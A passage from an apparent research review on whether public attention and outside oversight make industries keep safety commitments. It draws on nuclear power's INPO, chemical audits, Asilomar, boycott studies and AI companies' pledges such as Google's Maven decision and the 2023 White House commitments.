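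Two studies found that the audits had no discernible effect on emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared how emissions changed at members' and non-members' plants once auditing began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants.

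The most likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress, but had no standard for how low its emissions had to be. A company with excellent paperwork and high emissions could pass. Researchers call this symbolic compliance, which means meeting a commitment in words or paperwork without changing the conduct it was meant to change. We therefore can't tell from these audits whether outside inspectors would have helped if they had checked emissions and could have punished companies for them.

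### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission concluded that autumn that the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence", and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). At a meeting with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three months later, INPO's chairman, William Lee, dated the idea to April and May 1979, before the presidential commission had reported (NRC transcript, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). Lee had an interest in presenting INPO as the industry's own idea, but he also made the unflattering admission that the utilities had treated obeying regulations as if it were the same thing as safety.

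The utilities believed that another bad accident at any plant could put them all out of business. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard account of INPO, takes its title from this predicament and draws on more than a hundred interviews. The US commission on the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling, and the chapter *Changing Business as Usual* in its report describes how INPO's inspections worked by then.

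INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of a typical 20-person team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks analysing the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing their report. Utilities benefited from lending staff because the inspectors brought back what they had learned at other plants.

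Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. INPO told the public nothing, though at a larger dinner it congratulated the plants that had earned a 1.

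Insurance added a financial incentive to the fear of embarrassment. The utilities insured their plants against damage and lost power through a company they owned jointly, which charged lower premiums for plants with the best INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and the two would probably soon have been discussing whether it would lose its cover. No utility ever tried to leave. Lee had told the regulator in March 1980 about plans to link insurance to INPO, so the founders had considered penalties from the beginning.

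The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems from December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. After more inspections, meetings and letters, the utility, Philadelphia Electric, still had not satisfied them. The commission eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric proposed a recovery plan, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

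Peach Bottom suggests that INPO depended partly on government authority, since years of its private criticism had failed there before the regulator stepped in. The episode also made INPO's later criticism more frightening, because everyone had seen where it could lead. People in the industry sometimes play down the government's part, and Claims Journal (2010) reported that INPO worked through the involvement of chief executives and tough private criticism, not through federal authority or costly penalties. The arrangement also rested partly on trust, since the agreements between INPO and the regulator were not legally binding, according to GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress.

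#### Did plants become safer?

American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90 percent of the time by 2010. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and *Changing Business as Usual* reports that the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. Running time is the weakest of these measures because a plant can produce more electricity by skipping repairs. The drop in emergency shutdowns suggests that plants didn't do this, since skipped repairs would tend to cause more of them.

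It is harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both INPO and the regulator for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether an inspector can be impartial when the industry funds it. The best evidence for INPO is probably Peach Bottom, where the inspectors' warnings and the executives' dismissals are on record.

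INPO also outlasted the public alarm that led to its creation. Its budget rose from $11 million in 1980 to $99 million in 2010, well ahead of inflation. By contrast, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, oil companies said they would fund more research on cleaning up spills, then forgot about it as memories of the accident faded. The utilities had tied their commitment to insurance premiums, which came due every year regardless of public attention to Three Mile Island.

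### Genetic engineering: a promise before the alarm

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and those that would insert DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger. The riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research,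 issued similar guidelines in June 1976.

The loudest public dispute came afterwards. That summer, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, responded to Harvard University's plan for a new laboratory by holding heated hearings and suspending the riskier experiments for months. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate the research.

Public concern on that scale cannot have caused a moratorium that came two years earlier. Scientists may have acted partly because they expected public concern, since an accident would have invited outside control and lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be liable for harm. But scientists also caused much of the concern, because many people first heard that the research might be dangerous from the scientists doing it. Anyone who saw only the hearings of 1976 and the rules in force by 1977 could easily conclude that the public had forced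 scientists to be careful.

As in other industries, companies in genetic engineering made safety commitments after the public had become alarmed. Genentech, one of the first firms to use the technology commercially, was founded in 1976, as the controversy grew. The NIH guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money, so a privately funded company could legally ignore them. Most companies said they would comply, and they had several reasons to. Bills in Congress would have extended the rules to industry, and voluntary compliance made legislation look less necessary. Genentech did some of its early work with a University of California laboratory that depended on federal grants and had to follow the rules anyway. In 1977 Cambridge passed an ordinance that made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies.

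The NIH also made compliance easier. It let companies submit their plans for review while keeping trade secrets confidential, and it relaxed the guidelines from the end of the 1970s as scientists became less worried. None of the bills in Congress became law. This looks like the forestalling of regulation in the model by Maxwell and colleagues, although growing evidence that the research was fairly safe would have weakened the case for a law anyway.

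Enforcement was patchy even where the rules were binding. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The journal *Science* reported the breach, and a Senate subcommittee then questioned those involved. The NIH could threaten to cut a university's grants, but it had no comparable power over a company.

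No known epidemic came out of these laboratories, but this is weak evidence that the guidelines worked, because later research suggested that the original danger was small. A promise to take precautions can look successful when the feared harm was unlikely anyway.

### Why a shared reputation is not enough

In all three fields, one careless organisation could hurt the rest. This largely explains why they made joint promises, but it explains much less about why any of them would keep those promises. Lenox (2004) observes in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the harm from failed self-regulation is often spread across the whole industry, with each company bearing only part of it.

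Suppose an accident would cost an industry 1,000 in lost trust, spread evenly over its members, and one company can reduce its chance of causing one by five percentage points by spending 10. That reduction is worth 50 to the industry, but the company's own share is only about 2 in an industry of 26 companies, like nuclear power in 2010, and about 0.3 among the 160 companies in Responsible Care in 1996. With these numbers, no company would spend the 10 to protect the industry's name, although all of them would gain if everyone did, since each would pay 10 and receive 50.

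Companies that share a reputation have a strong reason to want their competitors policed but only a weak reason to police themselves. The nuclear utilities responded by accepting inspectors, grades and an insurer that took the grades into account, while the chemical companies let each member of their program grade itself. Large, famous companies such as DuPont are partial exceptions, because they bear so much of the damage to the industry's reputation that protecting it may be worthwhile even if they act alone. This fits King and Lenox's finding that bigger and better-known companies were more likely to join the program.

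King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can both discover a breach and punish it. The nuclear regulator played this role for INPO. The chemical industry's auditors were outsiders, but they did not check the results that mattered most to the public. *Changing Business as Usual* adds two failures from other industries. American power companies wrote a voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and the federal environmental regulator stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. In 2004 the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks. It ended the programme as a failure in 2008, during the financial crisis.

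But besides a strong regulator, nuclear power also had few companies, fixed sites, similar plants and little competition, and the public bodies that set electricity prices could let utilities pass the cost of safety on to their customers. Any of these advantages might have made INPO work, and we can't tell which from one success. The evidence also leaves out cases in which public alarm led to no promise, as does the evidence on exposés that made technology companies give way.

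Nuclear power may soon provide a better test. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. If they stay out and build plants, researchers will finally have non-members to compare with members. But the start-ups' newer designs will make it hard to tell whether any difference in safety comes from INPO or from the reactors.

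## Statistical studies of coverage, boycotts and company statements

Studies that follow many companies allow comparisons that were not possible with INPO, which had every utility as a member. Most of them examine companies' statements, because annual reports and press releases are easy to collect, and only a few measure what the companies did.

### Annual reports after accidents

The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 embarrassed the whole oil industry. Patten (1992), in *Intra-industry environmental disclosures in response to the Alaskan oil spill*, measured how many pages 21 large American oil companies other than Exxon devoted to the environment in their annual reports for 1988 and 1989. The amount rose significantly, with larger increases at bigger companies and at part-owners of Alyeska, a pipeline company that also faced liability for its slow response to the spill.

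The result fits legitimacy theory, the idea that companies publish such material to keep public approval when something threatens it. But Alyeska's owners would have had more to report than other companies even without public attention. It also isn't clear how threatened the rest of the industry was. The spill pushed up American petrol prices, and Patten and Nance, in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, suggest that investors in 25 other oil companies took this as good news. Any pressure on those companies probably came from the public or lawmakers, not shareholders.

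All 21 companies also faced the same headlines, so anything else that changed between 1988 and 1989 could explain the increase. Comparing five accidents helps a little. Australian companies in the affected industries wrote significantly more about social and environmental matters after Bhopal, the *Exxon Valdez* spill and two accidents in Australia, but not after the *Kirki* oil spill off Western Australia, which received the least coverage of the five. However, each comparison involved only seven to ten companies, and the accidents differed in much more than coverage.

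*The public disclosure of environmental performance information* (Brown and Deegan, 1998) compared press coverage of nine Australian industries' environmental effects from 1981 to 1994 with disclosures in companies' annual reports. In most of the industries, more coverage was associated with significantly more disclosure. Brown and Deegan attribute this to agenda-setting, in which coverage raises public concern and companies respond to it. However, environmental damage could also explain the association, since an industry that does more damage gives journalists more to write about and has more to explain to its shareholders.

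In interviews in 1995 and 1996, senior managers at the Australian companies BHP, Orica and Amcor said media attention influenced their incentive to disclose. They probably meant it, since the reason is unflattering. But longer reports aren't necessarily more honest. In a sample of Australian annual reports for 1991, companies promoted their environmental achievements and left out their failures.

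Much of the variation between companies is habit. Alciatore and Callaway Dee (2006), in *Environmental Disclosures in the Oil and Gas Industry*, found that oil companies disclosed more during the 1990s as regulatory pressure grew, but the companies that disclosed most in 1989 were generally still ahead in 1998. A researcher comparing them in a single year could mistake an old policy for a response to the news. *Voluntary social reporting in three FTSE sectors*, which follows five British companies from 1975 to 1997, found that legitimacy theory explained disclosure in only some cases.

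### Boycotts, step by step

A boycott is easier to study than general coverage because it targets a specific company and starts on a known date. It also works largely through the news. When the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, called a boycott of Heinz's StarKist tuna over the killing of dolphins, the aim was to spoil the company's wholesome image. The institute's director did not claim that the boycott would reduce Heinz's revenue.

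*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) examines which boycotted companies concede. About a quarter did, according to the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics. Companies conceded more often when the boycott received heavy coverage, especially if their reputation had already fallen. But the coverage may not have caused the concessions, because a boycott with a strong case may both attract reporters and persuade the company.

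Companies can also respond without conceding anything. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, tested whether boycotted companies start publicising their good works, such as disaster relief or support for the arts. They went further than most researchers in trying to isolate the effect of a boycott.

The researchers searched six national American newspapers for boycotts of publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. Dropping companies with missing data left 221 cases, over issues ranging from labour and the environment to race and religion. For each case, they counted the company's press releases about its good works in the six months before the boycott and the six months after. They excluded news such as awards, because the company doesn't choose when to announce those.

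The average rose from 2.42 releases to 3.37. Companies in general might have been publicising more good works over those years, so McDonnell and King compared the targets with companies that nobody was boycotting. For each target, they drew three companies at random from the 500 largest public companies with the same level of reputation in *Fortune* magazine's ranking. They kept the one whose earlier number of good-works releases was closest to the target's, and used company size to break ties.

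| | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boycotted companies | 2.42 | 3.37 | +0.95 |
| Matched companies | 2.61 | 2.41 | −0.20 |

The boycotted companies issued about 1.15 more releases than they would have if they had followed the slight downward trend of their matches. The full statistical model, which also accounts for each company's other press releases, estimates an increase of roughly 58 percent, which is only about one extra press release per company in half a year.

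This step removes any trend that the two groups shared. It also removes lasting differences between companies, such as a bigger public relations department, because it compares each company with its own past. But it can't separate the effect of the boycott from the effect of the conduct that provoked it. A company that has just closed a factory or run an offensive advertisement may want good publicity even if nobody calls a boycott, and McDonnell and King did not match companies on what they had done wrong.

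To examine coverage itself, they then compared boycotted companies with one another. They counted newspaper articles about each boycott after the day it was announced, excluding those about a concession, because coverage of a company's response could otherwise have been counted as a cause of that response. They also adjusted for the company's size, reputation, industry and earlier press releases, the issue in dispute, and how likely the company was to face a boycott. After these adjustments, each additional article was associated with a 12 percent higher rate of press releases about good works.

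#### Where the separation fails

The 12 percent estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the correlation between coverage and later good-works releases was −0.02, practically zero. The estimate could still be right, because the adjustments may uncover a relationship that other differences between companies were hiding. But readers have to trust that McDonnell and King adjusted for the right things.

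They could not adjust for how bad the conduct was. In their own examples, a civil rights group's boycott of Toyota over a racially offensive commercial received more coverage than a string teachers' boycott of Burger King over a commercial that made cellists look nerdy. Toyota would have had more reason to repair its image even if coverage had been equal. Adjusting for the broad issue, such as race or labour, removes only part of this difference.

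*Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) found that companies with a responsible image were more likely to face boycotts. Boycotts of companies with strong reputations also drew about 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of companies with none, according to research by King (2011) described in Reason's *People Are Calling for Fans to Boycott the L.A. Clippers*. Publicizing good works may therefore attract coverage, as well as being a response to it. McDonnell and King counted articles and press releases over the same six months, so they can't rule out that the press releases attracted the articles.

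Comparing boycotts by type of organiser may not isolate the effect of news coverage on companies. King told the Kellogg School of Management that formal organisations get more coverage than looser groups, probably because journalists already know them. But an established organisation may also have lawyers, money and a record of winning, any of which could worry a company even without news coverage.

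The sample also leaves out boycotts that no national newspaper mentioned. McDonnell and King argue that the targets of these boycotts probably didn't respond, so including them would strengthen the link with coverage. This is plausible, but it assumes part of what the study set out to test.

### A change of subject

None of the press releases issued after a boycott mentioned the boycott. The releases did not get longer or become more likely to announce a donation, and the donations did not get larger. Because companies issued more releases, they may still have given more in total. They may also have publicised projects they would otherwise have carried out quietly.

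Companies' responses depended strongly on how many press releases about their good works they had recently issued. Those that had issued none hardly reacted to coverage. Among those that had issued three, heavy coverage more than doubled the chance that they would issue at least four after the boycott. This suggests that many companies did what their public relations staff already knew how to do. Highly regarded companies that had already issued many such releases were somewhat less likely to respond, perhaps because they thought their reputation would protect them.

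Companies can also look better without behaving better by publishing only the harmless figures in their environmental reports. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) studied this in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, using data on 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They compared the share of relevant environmental indicators that each company disclosed with the share of its total environmental damage that those indicators covered.

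In an earlier version of the paper, Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railway that emits 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81 percent, which makes it look very open. If the five missing pollutants cause 49 percent of the damage, the published figures cover only 51 percent of it, and the railway's score for selective disclosure is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that published only its few worst pollutants would have a negative score.

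In that version, companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. Companies with one standard deviation more damage scored nearly half a standard deviation lower on selectivity. The relationship was stronger in countries with more environmental groups and stronger civil rights, though neither made companies more open on average. This fits the part of Lyon and Maxwell's disclosure model in which scrutiny makes companies with poor reputations more open.

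However, Marquis and Toffel inferred scrutiny from each company's environmental damage and the location of its headquarters, rather than counting news stories about it. Their damage figures came from a commercial model that estimated pollution from a company's revenue in each of its industries, so a company with a high damage figure is one in polluting industries, and may run cleaner plants than its competitors. A company that publishes nothing also gets a score of zero, the same as one that publishes everything, so the study can't show whether scrutiny makes some companies go silent, as Lyon and Maxwell also predict.

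### Can statements lead to better conduct?

These studies give much stronger evidence that public attention affects what companies say than that it affects what they do. The concessions King studied come closest to conduct, but a company can reverse a concession once the boycott ends. In the chemical industry, where researchers measured conduct across many companies, members of Responsible Care did not cut pollution faster than non-members.

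Still, a statement made for show may have real effects later. Collecting the figures for an environmental report may alert managers to problems they had been able to ignore, and publishing a figure makes it awkward to report a worse one next year. King and McDonnell's finding about responsible companies also suggests that such statements can matter. They argue that a good image creates expectations, which make misconduct more noticeable and more damaging to the company.

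*Mandatory environmental disclosures in a legitimacy theory context* found that American oil refiners that had to disclose legal sanctions for breaking environmental rules went on to commit fewer violations. The study attributes this to managers trying to repair their companies' public standing. But sanctions can cost money and attract inspectors, so the refiners might have improved even without disclosure. Companies also tend to do better by chance the year after an unusually bad one.

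The evidence from share prices after BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico is more ambiguous. Dana Wallace of Florida State University found that other companies drilling off the American coast lost value, but those with more extensive environmental disclosures lost less. Investors seem to have believed that these companies were better prepared for an accident or for new rules. The disclosures may have reflected real preparation, or they may only have impressed investors. Disclosure increased after this spill too.

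The refinery result also concerns legally required disclosure. A refiner could not omit its sanctions and write about good works such as tree planting instead, which is roughly what companies do when they respond to a boycott. Mandatory disclosure may well improve conduct even if voluntary statements have little effect.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

Of these findings, the ones about company statements probably apply best to AI companies. Announcements take them little effort, and the best-known ones have public relations staff and valuable reputations. If they behave like the companies in McDonnell and King's sample, they will respond to bad press with more positive announcements, some unrelated to the criticism. A new fund for AI in schools, announced a month after a safety scandal, would be little indication of whether the company had fixed the problem.

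It is less clear that heavy coverage would make AI companies concede. King's results come from a period when boycotts were less common. In 2017 King told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that the effect might be weakening because so many companies were under attack from both political sides. King added that a target might do better to wait for the news to move on. This was a suggestion rather than a measured result, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the older figures now.

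Conduct is the hardest part of these studies to transfer to AI. Marquis and Toffel could score a railway because researchers have a fairly settled list of pollutants and estimates of the damage each does. AI safety has no comparable list. If a company publishes the results of 22 safety tests, outsiders may not know that it ran 27, let alone whether the other five covered the most serious dangers. Labour conditions are harder to measure than pollution, and clothing companies that adopted codes of conduct to avoid being associated with sweatshops often monitored themselves. But a factory inspector can talk to the workers and check whether the fire exits are locked. Outsiders cannot see much of the conduct that matters in AI, such as how long a company tests a model before release or what its staff do about a worrying result.

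There are also too few leading AI companies to repeat these methods. McDonnell and King had 221 cases, and they chose not to match companies within the same industry because a scandal at one can hurt its competitors. The only close matches for a leading AI company are its competitors, which often appear in the same news stories. It might be better to compare different dangers within the same company. Suppose chatbots' effects on teenagers are in the news for months while an equally serious security flaw gets no coverage. If several companies work much harder on the first problem, attention is a likely reason, though parents' lawsuits or a pending law could be another. Researchers would also need independent records of the companies' work on each problem.

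## AI companies' pledges from 2018 to 2025 and what prompted them

There are too few leading AI companies for that kind of statistical analysis, but their pledges are dated, and leaked emails, open letters and lawsuits show much of what came before each one. We can therefore ask who was pressing a company, what else it had to fear and what its promise required it to give up.

### Google and Project Maven

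In September 2017 Google won work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to find objects in drone footage. Its executives immediately worried about press coverage. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist of Google's cloud business, calling the deal "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, expected the news to get out eventually and asked whether Google should release it first. Google did not, and worked through another contractor on terms that kept the Pentagon from naming Google without the company's approval. Fear of coverage made Google more secretive before any story had appeared, but no more cautious. The published emails discuss how to present the contract, and none suggests turning it down.

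Gizmodo broke the story of Google's military AI contract in March 2018. Employees had been discussing the project on an internal mailing list the week before, so the coverage gave a public audience to an existing argument. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, and by mid-April Google was promising them ethical principles, according to Fortune (2018). About a dozen people resigned. On 31 May The Intercept published internal emails about the contract, and the next morning Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would let it lapse in 2019. Greene said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018).

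The Intercept (2018) noted that day that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI work. A week later, Google ruled out some of this work when it published seven principles and a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Google could have argued that the pledge still allowed Maven, the contract that had led to it, because software that labels vehicles in drone video does not injure anyone by itself and the company had always called the project "non-offensive".

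Google still gave up money. Greene had told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, but Black wrote in an email that Google's share was $15 million over 18 months and that spending was budgeted to reach $250 million a year. The Intercept took the $250 million as Google's expected revenue, though Black may have meant the budget of the whole programme. In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications.

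The drone programme lost relatively little when Google's contract ended. According to Lawfare, the military kept using Google's algorithms, maintained by another company, until Apple bought that company in early 2020. Palantir, a data analytics company, became the programme's main industry partner, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

#### Staff or headlines?

Belfield (2020) argues in *Activism by the AI Community* that the protesters had unusual bargaining power. Skilled AI researchers were scarce and hard to replace, and even newcomers to the industry could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. If this bargaining power was what persuaded Google, the protest might have worked without press coverage. But Belfield also points out that Google depends on consumers more than a company like Palantir does, and that tech workers were good at getting journalists interested.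 Google faced pressure from its employees and from publicity at the same time in spring 2018, so those events can't show how much each contributed.

Later events offer a little evidence about what prompted the pledges. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the weapons and surveillance pledges it had made during a staff revolt in 2018. Google's *Responsible AI* explains that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that the removal came two weeks after President Trump's inauguration, which Google's chief executive had attended. Google's post also announced an expanded version of its frontier safety framework. The company had promised governments that it would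 publish such a framework by a summit in Paris, which was six days away, so they were about to ask about that commitment.

In the spring of 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees, and later about 1,000, signed a letter of protest, but Google went ahead. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports several reasons why staff had lost influence. Layoffs had made tech jobs less secure. According to an engineer who resigned over Maven, Google had also closed many of the mailing lists and the internal social network that staff once used to organise. Most of Google's competitors had signed similar contracts. Belfield had warned in 2020 that workers would lose power if the supply of talent caught up with demand.

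OpenAI's similar deal with the Pentagon also drew more public scrutiny than Google's. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and Altman apologised and said the company would renegotiate parts of the deal. Google defended its contract, even though legal experts told Nolan it looked more permissive than OpenAI's. This is some evidence that public attention matters apart from staff pressure. The comparison is not fair, though, because OpenAI had just publicly supported the limits Anthropic was insisting on, which made its own deal look worse.

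### Facial recognition in June 2020

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that Amazon was selling its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to police, and then led a coalition demanding that the company stop (ACLU, 2020). Research by Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji showed that such software had racial and gender biases, and a 2019 federal study supported their findings. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* reports that investors were also pressing Amazon. The company still kept selling the software to police for two years. After a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020, protests spread across the country, and within four days in June three large companies announced limits on facial recognition.

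IBM went first. In a letter to Congress on 8 June, it said it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software and opposed using such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). The words "general purpose" mattered in 2023, when The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics system for the British government, including face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM maintained that this was consistent with its letter.

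On 10 June 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition. Organisations that used it to find trafficking victims and missing children could continue. Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely in May 2021 (ACLU of Washington, 2021). It was unclear whether "police" included federal agents, and in 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition.

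Microsoft said on 11 June 2020 that it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". It was not supplying any at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020), so the promise risked only future sales. The promise has lasted because Congress hasn't passed such a law.

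This episode is closer than most to the comparison researchers want, in which attention rises for reasons unrelated to the danger. Facial recognition played no part in Floyd's death, and nobody had published important new evidence against the software that month. The danger was the same as in 2019, but far more people were thinking about the police, so attention very likely explains the timing.

It is harder to say how the protests led to the pledges. Amazon gave no reason for acting when it did, according to Pisani's *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* (2020), but its statement mentioned that Congress seemed ready to regulate. On the day of IBM's letter, Democrats in Congress had introduced a police reform bill that would limit federal agents' use of facial recognition. Because of the protests, then, these companies risked a new law as well as embarrassment.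 Microsoft, however, had been asking for a law since 2018, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules* (2020). Amazon kept its moratorium after Senate negotiations over the police bill collapsed in September 2021, which is weak evidence against the view that it only wanted to forestall regulation.

### How staff use other companies' failures

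Outsiders rarely see what happens inside a company between a news story and a new policy. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies, in fields ranging from banking and health care to social media. All had worked at companies whose algorithms raised questions of fairness or bias, and knew something about how management set priorities.

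Every interviewee mentioned fear of bad press as a reason for companies to take these questions seriously. Six said it was useful to have a list of other companies' public failures, and one called this the most effective argument. A few relied on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. An employee's warning that a hiring program might discriminate is more than speculation when the employee can show headlines about a competitor's program that did.

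A story about one company can change another's behaviour, perhaps years later. Studies that match each company with its own coverage, as McDonnell and King's did, would miss this effect.

Bad press also raises legal risks. One interviewee said that the more an issue is in the news, the more likely someone is to sue over it, and that even a weak lawsuit can force a company to hand over embarrassing documents.

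Fear of criticism in the press can also discourage visible safety work. One interviewee's social media company was working on responsible AI but would not talk about it, or introduce any measure that made the work visible, in case journalists found fault with it. Lyon and Maxwell predicted that scrutiny would make some companies say less, but this company held back visible safeguards as well as statements. A count of public commitments would have missed its work entirely. Praise was a much weaker motive than blame, although one organisation felt it had to live up to an ethics award it had won.

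The interviews can't show how often bad press works, because Wang and colleagues were looking for things that had succeeded and recruited people through their own networks, social media and referrals. Nearly all the interviewees also named legal compliance as a motive, and ten said that responsible AI ultimately came second to a useful product and financial success. Many said excitement over ChatGPT and similar systems had made people more aware of AI's harms, but in many cases eagerness to launch products grew faster than concern. None of the interviewees mentioned collective protest by employees, which had mattered so much at Google.

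### ChatGPT and the promises to governments

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023, thousands of people, including well-known AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

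On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to reward people who reported security flaws. They would help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

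Some of the AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House are easy to check, such as paying outsiders who find flaws. Others are harder to check because they are vague. For example, the companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams" without specifying what power those teams should have. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to break the text into 30 yes-or-no questions before they could grade the companies, which averaged 53 percent. The White House set up no way of monitoring the companies.

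The July commitments also covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company behind the leaders could keep releasing models without the commitments applying. In September the White House extended the scope for new signatories to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

Public attention was very high by then, but several other causes could explain the pledge. The companies' leaders may have believed in the danger, as their signatures on the extinction statement suggest. That can't be the whole explanation, because Meta made the same commitments while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was publicly ridiculing the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. The companies may also have expected binding rules. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, the White House was preparing an executive order, and the companies said they would keep to the commitments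 until regulations on the same issues came into force. A company hoping to make a law unnecessary could agree to that wording, and so could one that wanted a law and was filling the gap.

Public attention most likely affected the pledges indirectly. ChatGPT made AI an issue the president had to be seen acting on, and the White House then asked companies for promises that would have been embarrassing to refuse. If so, how much the public worried mattered less than whether a government decided to use that worry.

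The next pledge came on 21 May 2024, when 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frontier safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Each promised to define the point at which a severe risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. Unlike the White House commitments, this pledge set a deadline and a condition for stopping, although each company chose its own thresholds.

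No particular news story did much to prompt the Seoul commitments. Governments had planned the summit for months, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks, so the commitments mostly extended this practice to other companies. Vox had revealed OpenAI's exit contracts four days earlier, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

### Promises without an outcry

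OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when few people outside the field had heard of the company. In it, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

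The founders' beliefs, perhaps together with a wish to attract researchers who shared them, explain OpenAI's charter better than the Google employees' letter about Maven does. The two appeared in the same month, so a researcher matching pledges with headlines could mistake the charter for a response to the letter. But OpenAI said it had been refining the strategy for two years, and the charter deals with a race to build a future technology, which wasn't what the Google staff were protesting. The promise was also easy to make in 2018, since no project was close to building that technology and OpenAI itself would judge whether the condition was met.

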